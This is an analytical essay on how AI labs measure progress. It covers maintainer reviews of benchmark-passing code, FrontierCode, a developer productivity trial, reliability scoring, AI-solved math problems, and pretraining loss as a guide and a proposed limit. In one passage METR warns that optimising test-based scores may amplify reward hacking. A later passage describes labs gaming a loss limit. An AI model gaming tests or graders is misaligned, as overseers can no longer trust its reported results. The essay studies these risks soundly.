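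The agent's work still had some value. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. These estimates were rough and covered only four changes. Both projects have stricter standards than most software projects, and the reviewers did not maintain either of them.

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is much better evidence. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 changes by five models and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each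 model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which gives a model with 34% credit for 50%. With this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without it, they were 35 points lower. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The true gap could be smaller or larger than this. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes and accepted them for that reason, which would make both the 68% and the gap too high. But they were also told to ignore missing tests, the one fault that all four passing changes had in the first study, and this could make the gap too small.

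Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix differed between models, which is bad news for a lab that compares models by their test results. METR also converted both kinds of result into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
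| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 is the second-best model and almost ten times as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by the tests, but the two are level when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The individual figures are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and some of the estimated time horizons fall outside it. The maintainers' comments still support GPT-5's lower rating, since they found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

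METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, because each had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise after reading the maintainer's comments. It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose about 10 points a year more slowly than scores based on tests, but the difference was 4 points, with a standard error of 12, among models that led the field at release. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

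### FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge a model's change. It was built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grader runs ordinary tests on the model's change. It also runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, and checks that the change leaves unrelated files alone. A language model then judges style and readability against criteria that the maintainer wrote. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion important enough that failing it would stop a merge. Every other solution gets a weighted score.

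One task is to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, so the code would pass a test of the program's output. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. The maintainer had decided that this flaw should block the change from being merged.

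Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also rewards thoroughness, so if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Since an acceptable solution earns at most full marks, Fable must have cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts, and possibly in many more. But the tasks are meant to be challenging, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Fable's everyday changes are fit to merge.

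METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of changes their own projects had merged, so one maintainer's blockers will probably exclude some solutions another would accept. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having each author write a valid alternative solution and check that it passed. Outsiders can't easily judge how well that worked, because Cognition keeps the tasks private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the previous version "Not enough info".

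The two versions also give some evidence about how far a gain carries over. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model that the company made by applying further RL to Kimi K3.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

SWE-2's extra training added 5.8 points on the old version of the test and 6.2 on the new one, which came out after the model. So what SWE-2 learned still helped on larger and stricter tasks. But SWE-2 went from 2.4 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on the old version to 4.7 points behind it on the new one. Cognition wrote the test and trained the model, so SWE-2 may have had an advantage on both versions. Even so, a lab relying on the old version would have correctly concluded that its training had worked, but would have been mistaken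 in thinking it had overtaken a rival.

### The trial with experienced developers

Reviewers deciding whether to merge a model's code judge what it produced alone, whereas most programmers work with the model and correct it as they go. In notes on a talk by METR's Joel Becker, AI Engineer distinguishes METR's tests of autonomous work from its randomised trial, which measured the effect of letting developers use AI in their existing work.

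In a trial METR ran in 2025, sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it. The developers had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%.

The slowdown surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could complete around half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR now thinks the maintainer study makes it slightly less surprising, since developers have to read and repair changes that work but don't meet the project's standards. The trial's sample was small, and people who know a project very well may have the least to gain from help. As a measurement of AI tools, the trial is now mostly of historical interest because its models are long out of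 date. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because a lab that asks its engineers about a new model could be misled about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. The results suggested a speed-up, but they were hard to trust because the developers had changed their behaviour. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report*, developers kept some tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up, and any task they submitted might be randomly assigned to be done without AI.

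Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves five hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer withholds the five tasks on which AI helps from a study, the study will measure no saving.

Many developers had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to measure. Someone who supervises three agents for 90 minutes and finishes three tasks may record 90 minutes for each, although the average is 30 minutes per task. Both problems probably make AI look less useful than it is, and both get worse as the tools improve. METR is therefore changing the study design and exploring other methods, such as automated analysis of what coding agents did.

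### Usual and dependable performance

The developers in the trial could check the model's work. Someone who hands over a job without checking it needs a model that gets it right every time, and an ordinary score is a poor guide to that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reliability in 18 models, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly.

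The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strict score for a group is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each variant four times. If it was right $c_j$ times out of six on variant $j$, the estimate is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}.$$

One wrong answer out of 24 cuts a group's score to a third, since $\binom{5}{4}/\binom{6}{4} = 5/15$. On this measure the five best models averaged 86%. Small gaps between models also widen. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score.

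These figures do not apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong. They also do not show that people are more dependable than models. Individual people attempted one question per group and got 90.8% right, less than the five best models. Nobody tested people on the variants or had them repeat a question. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each of four questions would get all four right only 68% of the time. The models' errors differ from people's, however. In about 73% of their wrong answers, the models had misperceived a picture, and people found vision questions the easiest. Extra reasoning hardly helped with vision questions. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on them by three points, compared with 42 on mathematical and symbolic questions.

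Long jobs make small error rates expensive. Suppose that a job has 50 steps, that a model gets each one right 98% of the time, and that a single mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

To finish 90% of such jobs, the model would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. But independence is a strong assumption, and the same 98% can produce very different results without it:

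| How the errors fall | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Every job contains exactly one wrong step | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 36% |
| 2% of jobs go wrong at every step and the rest are perfect | 98% |

Kelly and colleagues' results suggest which row is realistic. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time on a single try. If repeated tries at the same question were independent, it would get four in a row right 91.5% of the time, but it actually did so 97.5% of the time. It nearly always fails on the same questions, so a user who needs one particular step done 50 times could test in advance whether Astra can do it. Failures on different questions are much closer to independent, even within a group of variants. Gemini 4 Carbon answered a single question correctly four times in a row 93.8% of the time. If its failures on different variants were independent, it would do this for all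 four variants in a group $0.938^4$, or 77%, of the time, and the actual figure was 80.5%. For a job made of 50 different steps, 36% may therefore be a reasonable first guess.

That estimate would still be too pessimistic for an agent that checks its work. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, each step is in effect 99% reliable, and it finishes about 60% of the jobs. If it repairs nine out of ten, it finishes 90%. Using a second model as the checker may help less than hoped, because models often fail in the same places. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while models rarely failed the other three.

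### From competition problems to open problems

Mathematics is the best evidence that benchmark gains can carry over to real work. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2026, models began to solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Those problems were a stronger test of research ability than Olympiad problems, which have known solutions and are designed for talented teenagers to finish in a few hours.

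Two of these solutions came from OpenAI in November. Huiberts calls the problems they solved "the two big open problems in optimization" in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Both concern linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. The possible plans form a shape with flat faces, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. A standard method moves along the edges from corner to corner, so it matters how long the shortest route between two corners can be.

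In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that any two corners of a shape with $n$ faces in $d$ dimensions are connected by a route of at most $n-d$ edges. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and three edges are enough to get between any two of its corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%, which left open whether some polynomial in $n$ and $d$ always limits the length. OpenAI's model proved that no such polynomial exists. The second result is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps has a polynomial limit that does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

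Huiberts writes that researchers had held different beliefs about the polynomial version of the Hirsch conjecture, so the model could not simply have filled in the details of an answer everyone expected. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) reports major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics, many related to questions he had posed or studied.

A smaller case involved a model that people could talk to. In the secretary problem, candidates arrive in random order and an employer must accept or reject each one on the spot. A good strategy picks the best candidate with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. A long-standing conjecture extends this guarantee to choosing a set of items under certain rules about which items can go together. Verdugo (2026) proves the conjecture for an important class of these rules in *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is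 True for Linear Matroids*, and traces the proof to a conversation with ChatGPT-6 Astra on 15 September. While finishing the paper two days later, Verdugo found that four other researchers had just posted the same result with an essentially identical approach.

This transfer was probably easier in mathematics than in coding for several reasons. The statement of the conjecture contains everything a solver has to achieve, with no unwritten house style to follow. The standard of success is also the same for practice problems as for research, since a proof is either valid or not. The program Lean could check the Hirsch proof line by line, but no program can replace a code maintainer's review as completely. OpenAI had also deliberately aimed at progress in mathematics.

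Research also rewards a model for its best attempt, as best-of-$k$ scoring does. A model with only a 1% chance of proving a conjecture on each independent try has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500, and a proof checker can pick out a successful attempt. The failed attempts use computing time but do no harm. When a company uses the same model to answer 500 customers, each failure affects a customer. The same model can therefore solve famous problems and still make mistakes counting mugs.

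How useful the contest scores were as a guide is harder to judge. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the Hirsch result took, what the instructions were or how much people steered the work. A list of solved problems also leaves out the problems that models tried and failed to solve. Practice on contest problems may not have caused the later success, since the same improvements in training could have raised both contest scores and research ability. But a lab that treated rising contest scores in 2025 as a sign that research mathematics was coming within reach would have been right.

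### Explaining the gap

When a benchmark gain does not carry over to real work, people usually blame narrow training, missing context, slow adoption by firms, or tests that leave out part of the job. The last explanation fits the maintainer studies most directly, because maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests, often for faults the tests did not cover. If labs use similar tests as graders in RL, training can also become narrow, because the model is not rewarded for learning what the tests ignore. METR warned in 2025 that working to raise such scores might amplify reward hacking without making people more productive.

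Missing context explains another part of the gap. Models do remarkably well on MirrorCode, where they can run the program they are rebuilding to see how it should behave. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rebuilt a program called gotree in several programming languages, at a cost of $100 to $400. On FrontierCode, a model gets a short description and has to infer the rest, which is much of the difficulty. Missing context can also make a benchmark too harsh. OpenAI points out that the bug reports behind many coding tasks were written for people working together, often with long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. A model under test has to work without those exchanges, whereas a real user could answer its questions.

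Slow adoption is a plausible reason why the economy changes less than benchmark scores, since a firm may need years to reorganise its work. But it cannot explain the results of the developer trial, where people had the tools and used them, and it is a poor explanation for what happens inside AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises OpenAI's measurements of its own research. Some researchers there use coding agents heavily, spending up to $23,000 a day on them. Without human help, the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

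We would expect this unevenness if models learn mainly what they practise, as Sutskever argues, but also if some tasks are just harder or depend more on knowledge that nobody has written down. SWE-2 is mild evidence against the extreme version of his argument, because its training gain held up on a new and stricter test. That test was still a coding benchmark from the same company, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

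A lab could separate some of these explanations by returning rejected changes to the model with the maintainer's comments. If the second version is good enough to merge, the model had the skill and lacked only the information. If the model makes the same kind of mistake on the next task, even after being given the project's rules, the lab probably has a training problem. The lab should also count the maintainer's time, because a model that needs three rounds of comments may not save any work.

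## Pretraining loss and small experiments as guides

A lab makes some of its most expensive decisions before it has a model that can produce finished work for people to review. It has to choose a network design and a mixture of text for a pretraining run that may take months. For these decisions, labs rely heavily on pretraining loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens in a text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token.

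Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model, having read "I", gives "really" a probability of 0.2. It then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The loss over these three tokens is

$$\frac{-\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5-\ln 0.1}{3} = \frac{1.609+0.693+2.303}{3} \approx 1.535,$$

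and the perplexity is $e^{1.535} \approx 4.64$. The three probabilities multiply to 0.01, and 4.64 is the cube root of $1/0.01$. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four or five equally likely words. OpenAI publishes its figures as log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss.

### Why labs value loss

Measuring loss requires no grader, because the text contains the right answer for every token. A held-out file of a million tokens provides a million small test items, compared with 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Neighbouring tokens are correlated, so these amount to fewer than a million independent items, but the sampling error is still usually tiny.

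Loss also changes smoothly where a benchmark score may not move at all. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the grader accepts only an exact match. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 will produce the whole answer about 0.1% of the time. At 0.7 it succeeds 2.8% of the time, and at 0.9, 35%. Over the same range, the loss per token falls steadily, from 0.69 to 0.36 to 0.11.

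A lower loss does not guarantee more correct predictions, though, because loss also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose two models each predict ten tokens, with two candidates each time. The first model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.001 once. The second gives it 0.55 seven times and 0.45 three times. The first model favours the right token nine times and has a loss of 0.70. The second favours it only seven times but has a lower loss, 0.66, because the first model's one confident mistake greatly raised its loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity ranks a more confident model higher only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. The proof shows that perplexity and accuracy can disagree, but not how often they do when a lab compares real training runs.

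### Forecasting a large run

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and gives forecasting as the example: a lab can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. The usual method is to train several small models with increasing amounts of computation $C$ and fit a curve such as

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}.$$

$E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation because text is not perfectly predictable. $A$ and $b$ set how far above the floor the small models start and how quickly the loss approaches it as computation increases.

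An invented example shows what the curve adds to a plain comparison. A lab tries two recipes at the three smallest sizes, and the last three rows show the results they would get at larger sizes if both stayed on their curves.

| Training operations | Loss with recipe A | Loss with recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| $10^{19}$ | 2.90 | 2.83 |
| $10^{20}$ | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.47 | 2.46 |
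| $10^{22}$ | 2.31 | 2.35 |
| $10^{23}$ | 2.19 | 2.26 |

Recipe B does better than recipe A in all three small experiments but worse in the large run. Its lead shrinks as computation increases, because each tenfold increase brings recipe A 80% of its previous gain and recipe B only 75%. This could happen if recipe B used a small, very clean dataset. A small experiment would use each document once, while a large run would have to repeat them many times, and the model would learn less from each pass.

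The forecast is also sensitive to small errors. If the third run with recipe A had come out at 2.68 instead of 2.66, the fitted curve would predict a loss of 2.31 at $10^{23}$ operations, and recipe B would look better. An error of 0.02 in one small run becomes an error of 0.12 when the lab extrapolates a thousandfold. Labs can reduce this sensitivity with more runs, and with runs closer to the final size, but the larger runs are expensive.

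### Choosing training text

Loss works best for comparing models trained on the same text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better models. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Because the training data varied, they ruled out comparing the models by their loss on one fixed text. A model trained on a lot of news, for example, would have a low loss on news articles even if it had learned little else.

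They instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and accepted noisier results. With $10^{19}$ training operations, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. This is useful evidence about small models, but a frontier training run can be millions of times larger. Kaplan replied that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, but that limit is still ten million times $10^{19}$.

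*DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, measured how often decisions of this kind turn out right. The researchers pretrained models on 25 collections of text, at sizes up to one billion parameters, and checked whether the small models picked the same collections as the largest ones. Ranking the collections by the results of models with 150 million parameters gave the right answer in about 80% of comparisons between pairs, where chance would give 50%. The researchers also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, and none did better for the same amount of computation. This is less surprising given the example above, where a small error in one run reversed the forecast.

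Small models rarely solve a programming problem and do little better than guessing on MMLU, so their scores are almost useless for telling which collection of training data is better. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probabilities the models gave to the correct answers were much more informative. With measures of this kind, small experiments predicted the better collection more than 80% of the time on benchmarks including MMLU and HumanEval, using a ten-thousandth of the target model's computation. A lab can therefore keep the benchmark's questions, which test something people care about, and replace its pass-or-fail scoring with something closer to loss.

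An 80% success rate is good for a method that uses so little compute, but it averages over easy and hard comparisons. A lab that has already discarded the bad collections and is choosing between two good ones should expect to be wrong more often. The largest models in the study were also small by 2026 standards.

*Signal and Noise* (2025), by Heineman and colleagues at the same institute, explains why some benchmarks are better than others for this. They define a benchmark's signal as how far apart it places better and worse models, and its noise as how much a score varies from one training step to the next. If ten recipes' scores span 10 points and a single run's score varies by 1 point between checkpoints, the ranking is informative, but if the scores span 3 points and the variation is 2, the ranking mostly reflects which checkpoint the lab happened to test. Across 30 benchmarks and 375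 models, benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio led to more reliable decisions. Labs can raise the ratio by dropping noisy subtasks, averaging over several checkpoints or switching from accuracy to a perplexity-based score.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Labs used loss in this way for years without publishing it for their leading models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a history of the company's loss figures and argued that loss should become a common measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to store a token that the model gave probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model with a loss of 0.904 could compress its test text to about 1.3 bits per token. In Pachocki's view, the other methods that labs use, including RL, mostly harness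 the intelligence that comes from compression. If he is right, a lab should judge how fast AI is advancing first by how much better its models are getting at compression.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Using private code avoids most of the contamination that affects public benchmarks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

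Small differences in loss add up over a long text. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and GPT-4o about 0.904. Over a typical 1,000 tokens, the gap of 0.028 means that GPT-4.5 gave the correct text a probability $e^{28}$ times higher, which is more than a trillion times.

The evidence for the bend in the curve has several possible weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from the measurement. The blog's writer doubts Ord's explanation, and such a large change would be hard to produce by chance.

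A real acceleration could still have a mundane cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Two years of research and unused computing power would then have reached the models all at once. The guess is plausible and fits the dates, but gw does not claim to know that it is true. If it is right, the recent slope is a poor basis for a forecast, because a lab can use up a backlog only once. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would help to separate the effects of better methods from those of larger runs in a way that a plot against dates cannot.

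Loss and the capability indices also show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely falling. The loss curve bent in 2026, with no matching bend in the indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss measures each prediction separately, whereas a model taking a benchmark may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. A model that has learned to use those tokens well can gain many points without predicting text any better. The mismatch may also be partly an artefact of the scales, since equal steps on an index need not be equal improvements.

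### Lower loss, lower score

In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with the company's own loss curve and a comparison of four OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The comparison shows a limit to how far a lab can rely on loss. The figures below are Kaplan's, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

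| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Rank by loss | Rank by index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 1 | 3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2 | 1 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 3 (tied) | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 3 (tied) | 4 |

GPT-4.5 is clearly the best of the four at predicting text, yet o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises by 22 points while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with RL to reason before answering, and pretraining loss does not reflect that training because labs measure it before RL. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

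Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The table supports the second half of this better than the first, since four models are too few to establish a minimum level of ability for any given loss. It also gives some support to Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the two models without reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss has the higher score. Loss may therefore be a good guide to which of two models is better when their later training is similar. But a lab cannot use it to decide whether to put more money into pretraining or RL, because pretraining loss does not measure the gains from RL.

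A lab could give two pretrained models the same short RL run before testing them. This would catch a model that predicts text well but learns poorly from RL, though a short run may not predict the result of a long one.

Pachocki had acknowledged much of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that he named himself, including progress outside pretraining and the unknown floor on loss. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.75 removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only a quarter if the floor is 0.30.

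Pachocki also accepted that loss is only distantly related to any particular ability. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and adding that he does not know what they will be. This matters for planning because a lab may be able to forecast next year's loss to two decimal places and still not know whether the model will be better at designing experiments or at writing contracts.

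### Making the number worse

Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not pass them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thinks loss has two weaknesses as a limit besides missing the gains from RL.

Labs could game a limit based on pretraining loss by deliberately making their loss worse. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises Kaplan's argument that a lab could change its training in ways that raise the loss but leave the model just as capable, with almost no downside. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since $-\ln 0$ is infinite, so is its loss. A less extreme version would be harder to notice. If one token in 100 contained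 a Z and the model gave each of those a probability of one in a billion, its loss would rise by about 0.2. A model with a loss of 0.70 would then appear to be at the level of GPT-4o.

Larsen and colleagues think that auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to see whether the loss falls back. They are less sure about changes that a lab might make for honest reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Such a change could raise the loss on the ordinary measure, and it would be hard to tell whether the lab had gamed the measure.

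The other weakness is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards RL. Faisal reports that Kaplan expects they would build smaller pretrained models and train them harder afterwards, which may be less safe. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, according to 凤凰网, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour a limit on loss as one measure among several.

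### Why two labs' losses are not comparable

Nobody can directly compare Anthropic's loss curve with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own private text. Code is often more predictable than prose, for example, so a model can have a lower loss because its maker tested it on more code. The companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

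Suppose that two models give exactly the same probability to a passage of 100 words, and that the negative logarithm of that probability is 117. The first lab's software cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the second lab's into 180. The losses are

$$\frac{117}{130} = 0.90 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{117}{180} = 0.65.$$

The models are equally good, but the second appears to have passed the point at which Pachocki expects new capabilities. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test text. Until somebody does, Kaplan advises comparing only the slopes of the two curves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Even the slopes can differ for the same improvement. If the 117 fell to 104 for both models, the first lab would report a drop of 0.10 and the second a drop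 of 0.07. Outsiders can reasonably ask whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves bend at about the same time, but they cannot tell from the curves which company is ahead.

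## How labs combine scores with judgement when choosing what to pursue

People have to decide whether a lab's next model should be better at mathematics or at office work, because loss curves and capability indices can't determine that. They also decide how much computing power each research method gets and whether a finished model is fit to release. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described some of these decisions in detail, including cases where the staff's impressions conflicted with the scores.

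### Why OpenAI aimed at mathematics

In a spring 2026 interview, Pachocki called mathematics the "North Star" of OpenAI's work on reasoning models. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* gives his reasons. It is easier to tell whether a model has solved a mathematics problem than whether it has written good software, and even an extremely hard problem can have a definite answer. The models' limits were also obvious. At first they could not solve simple problems, and later they could not solve olympiad problems, so the researchers always knew what to work on next.

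The scores showed how far the models had to go, but a test of office work would have shown a gap too, so OpenAI also had to judge that mathematics would teach its models something more widely useful. Pachocki says that mathematical reasoning transfers to AI research, and points out that many of the company's best researchers trained as mathematicians. This is weak evidence about models, because people who are good at mathematics may be good at research for reasons that do not apply to a model trained on mathematics problems. The open problems that OpenAI's models solved later in 2026 are good evidence that the choice succeeded within mathematics.

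Once the models had reached olympiad level and begun to do research mathematics, Pachocki thought they were capable enough to change the economy, so OpenAI turned its attention to how useful the next models would be in the real world. Usefulness is much harder to measure. Pachocki compares it to judging progress on very long tasks. A year-long mathematics project has a clear finish, but nobody can say for certain whether the first day went well.

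OpenAI's next milestone was an AI "research intern" by September 2026, but no single test defines one. Pachocki, its chief scientist, distinguishes an intern from a full researcher by how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions have to be. When asked what would still impress him, he described an idea from an AI that would intrigue him if someone on his team had proposed it. Nobody else can apply that standard and check the answer, though it may be a sensible one for a chief scientist.

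The First Proof challenge was closer to an ordinary test. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists released unpublished problems from their daily work and allowed a week for solutions. OpenAI had a promising model still in training, and James Lee, who led its training, began prompting it by hand. One problem came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and he says he has seen the model come up with ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to have in a week or two.

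Since the problems were unpublished, the model could not have memorised the answers. But Lee's prompting makes it hard to separate the model's ability from his own, and another lab could not repeat the test under the same conditions. OpenAI also needed experts to check whether particular proofs were correct. The interviewer recalled that the organisers had compared the AI solutions to nineteenth-century mathematics, with a lot of computation and little elegance. Pachocki replied that at least one proof was much shorter than the intended one.

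First Proof was therefore a poor way to compare models, but a better reason to change research goals, because a lab can learn a lot about whether an ability exists from one skilled person's good results. It made Pachocki feel more urgency, and mathematical results from the following autumn suggest that he interpreted it correctly.

### Reserving computing power for methods that scale

OpenAI explicitly reserves a large share of its computing power for the methods it believes do most to raise general ability and will keep working at a larger scale. Pachocki admits that this is not always the most efficient use, because the same computing power could slightly speed up many smaller projects. He worries more that a lab will take on too many projects to do the most important work.

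For example, suppose a lab can spend half its computing power each quarter on a batch of small fixes, which together add 5 points to its internal test scores. It could instead spend that half on a new training method that adds 2 points in the first quarter, 4 in the second, 6 in the third, and so on.

| Total gain after quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
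| New method | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 42 |

A manager who picks whatever will add most in the coming quarter will choose fixes that add 5 points over a new method that adds 2. If the new method improves only while people work on it, the manager will face the same choice every quarter and never start on it. Reserving a budget for the new method prevents this.

The rule works only if the lab can tell which methods will scale. Pachocki says OpenAI asks whether it understands a method, whether the method will scale, and whether the company can build on it later or it is a one-off. A trick that raises one coding score by teaching the model that test's conventions would be a one-off. Small training runs can help predict whether a method will scale, but a slight error in one can reverse the forecast. Pachocki calls this kind of discipline "regularization", a machine learning term for methods that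 stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here it means giving less credit to immediate gains that may not last.

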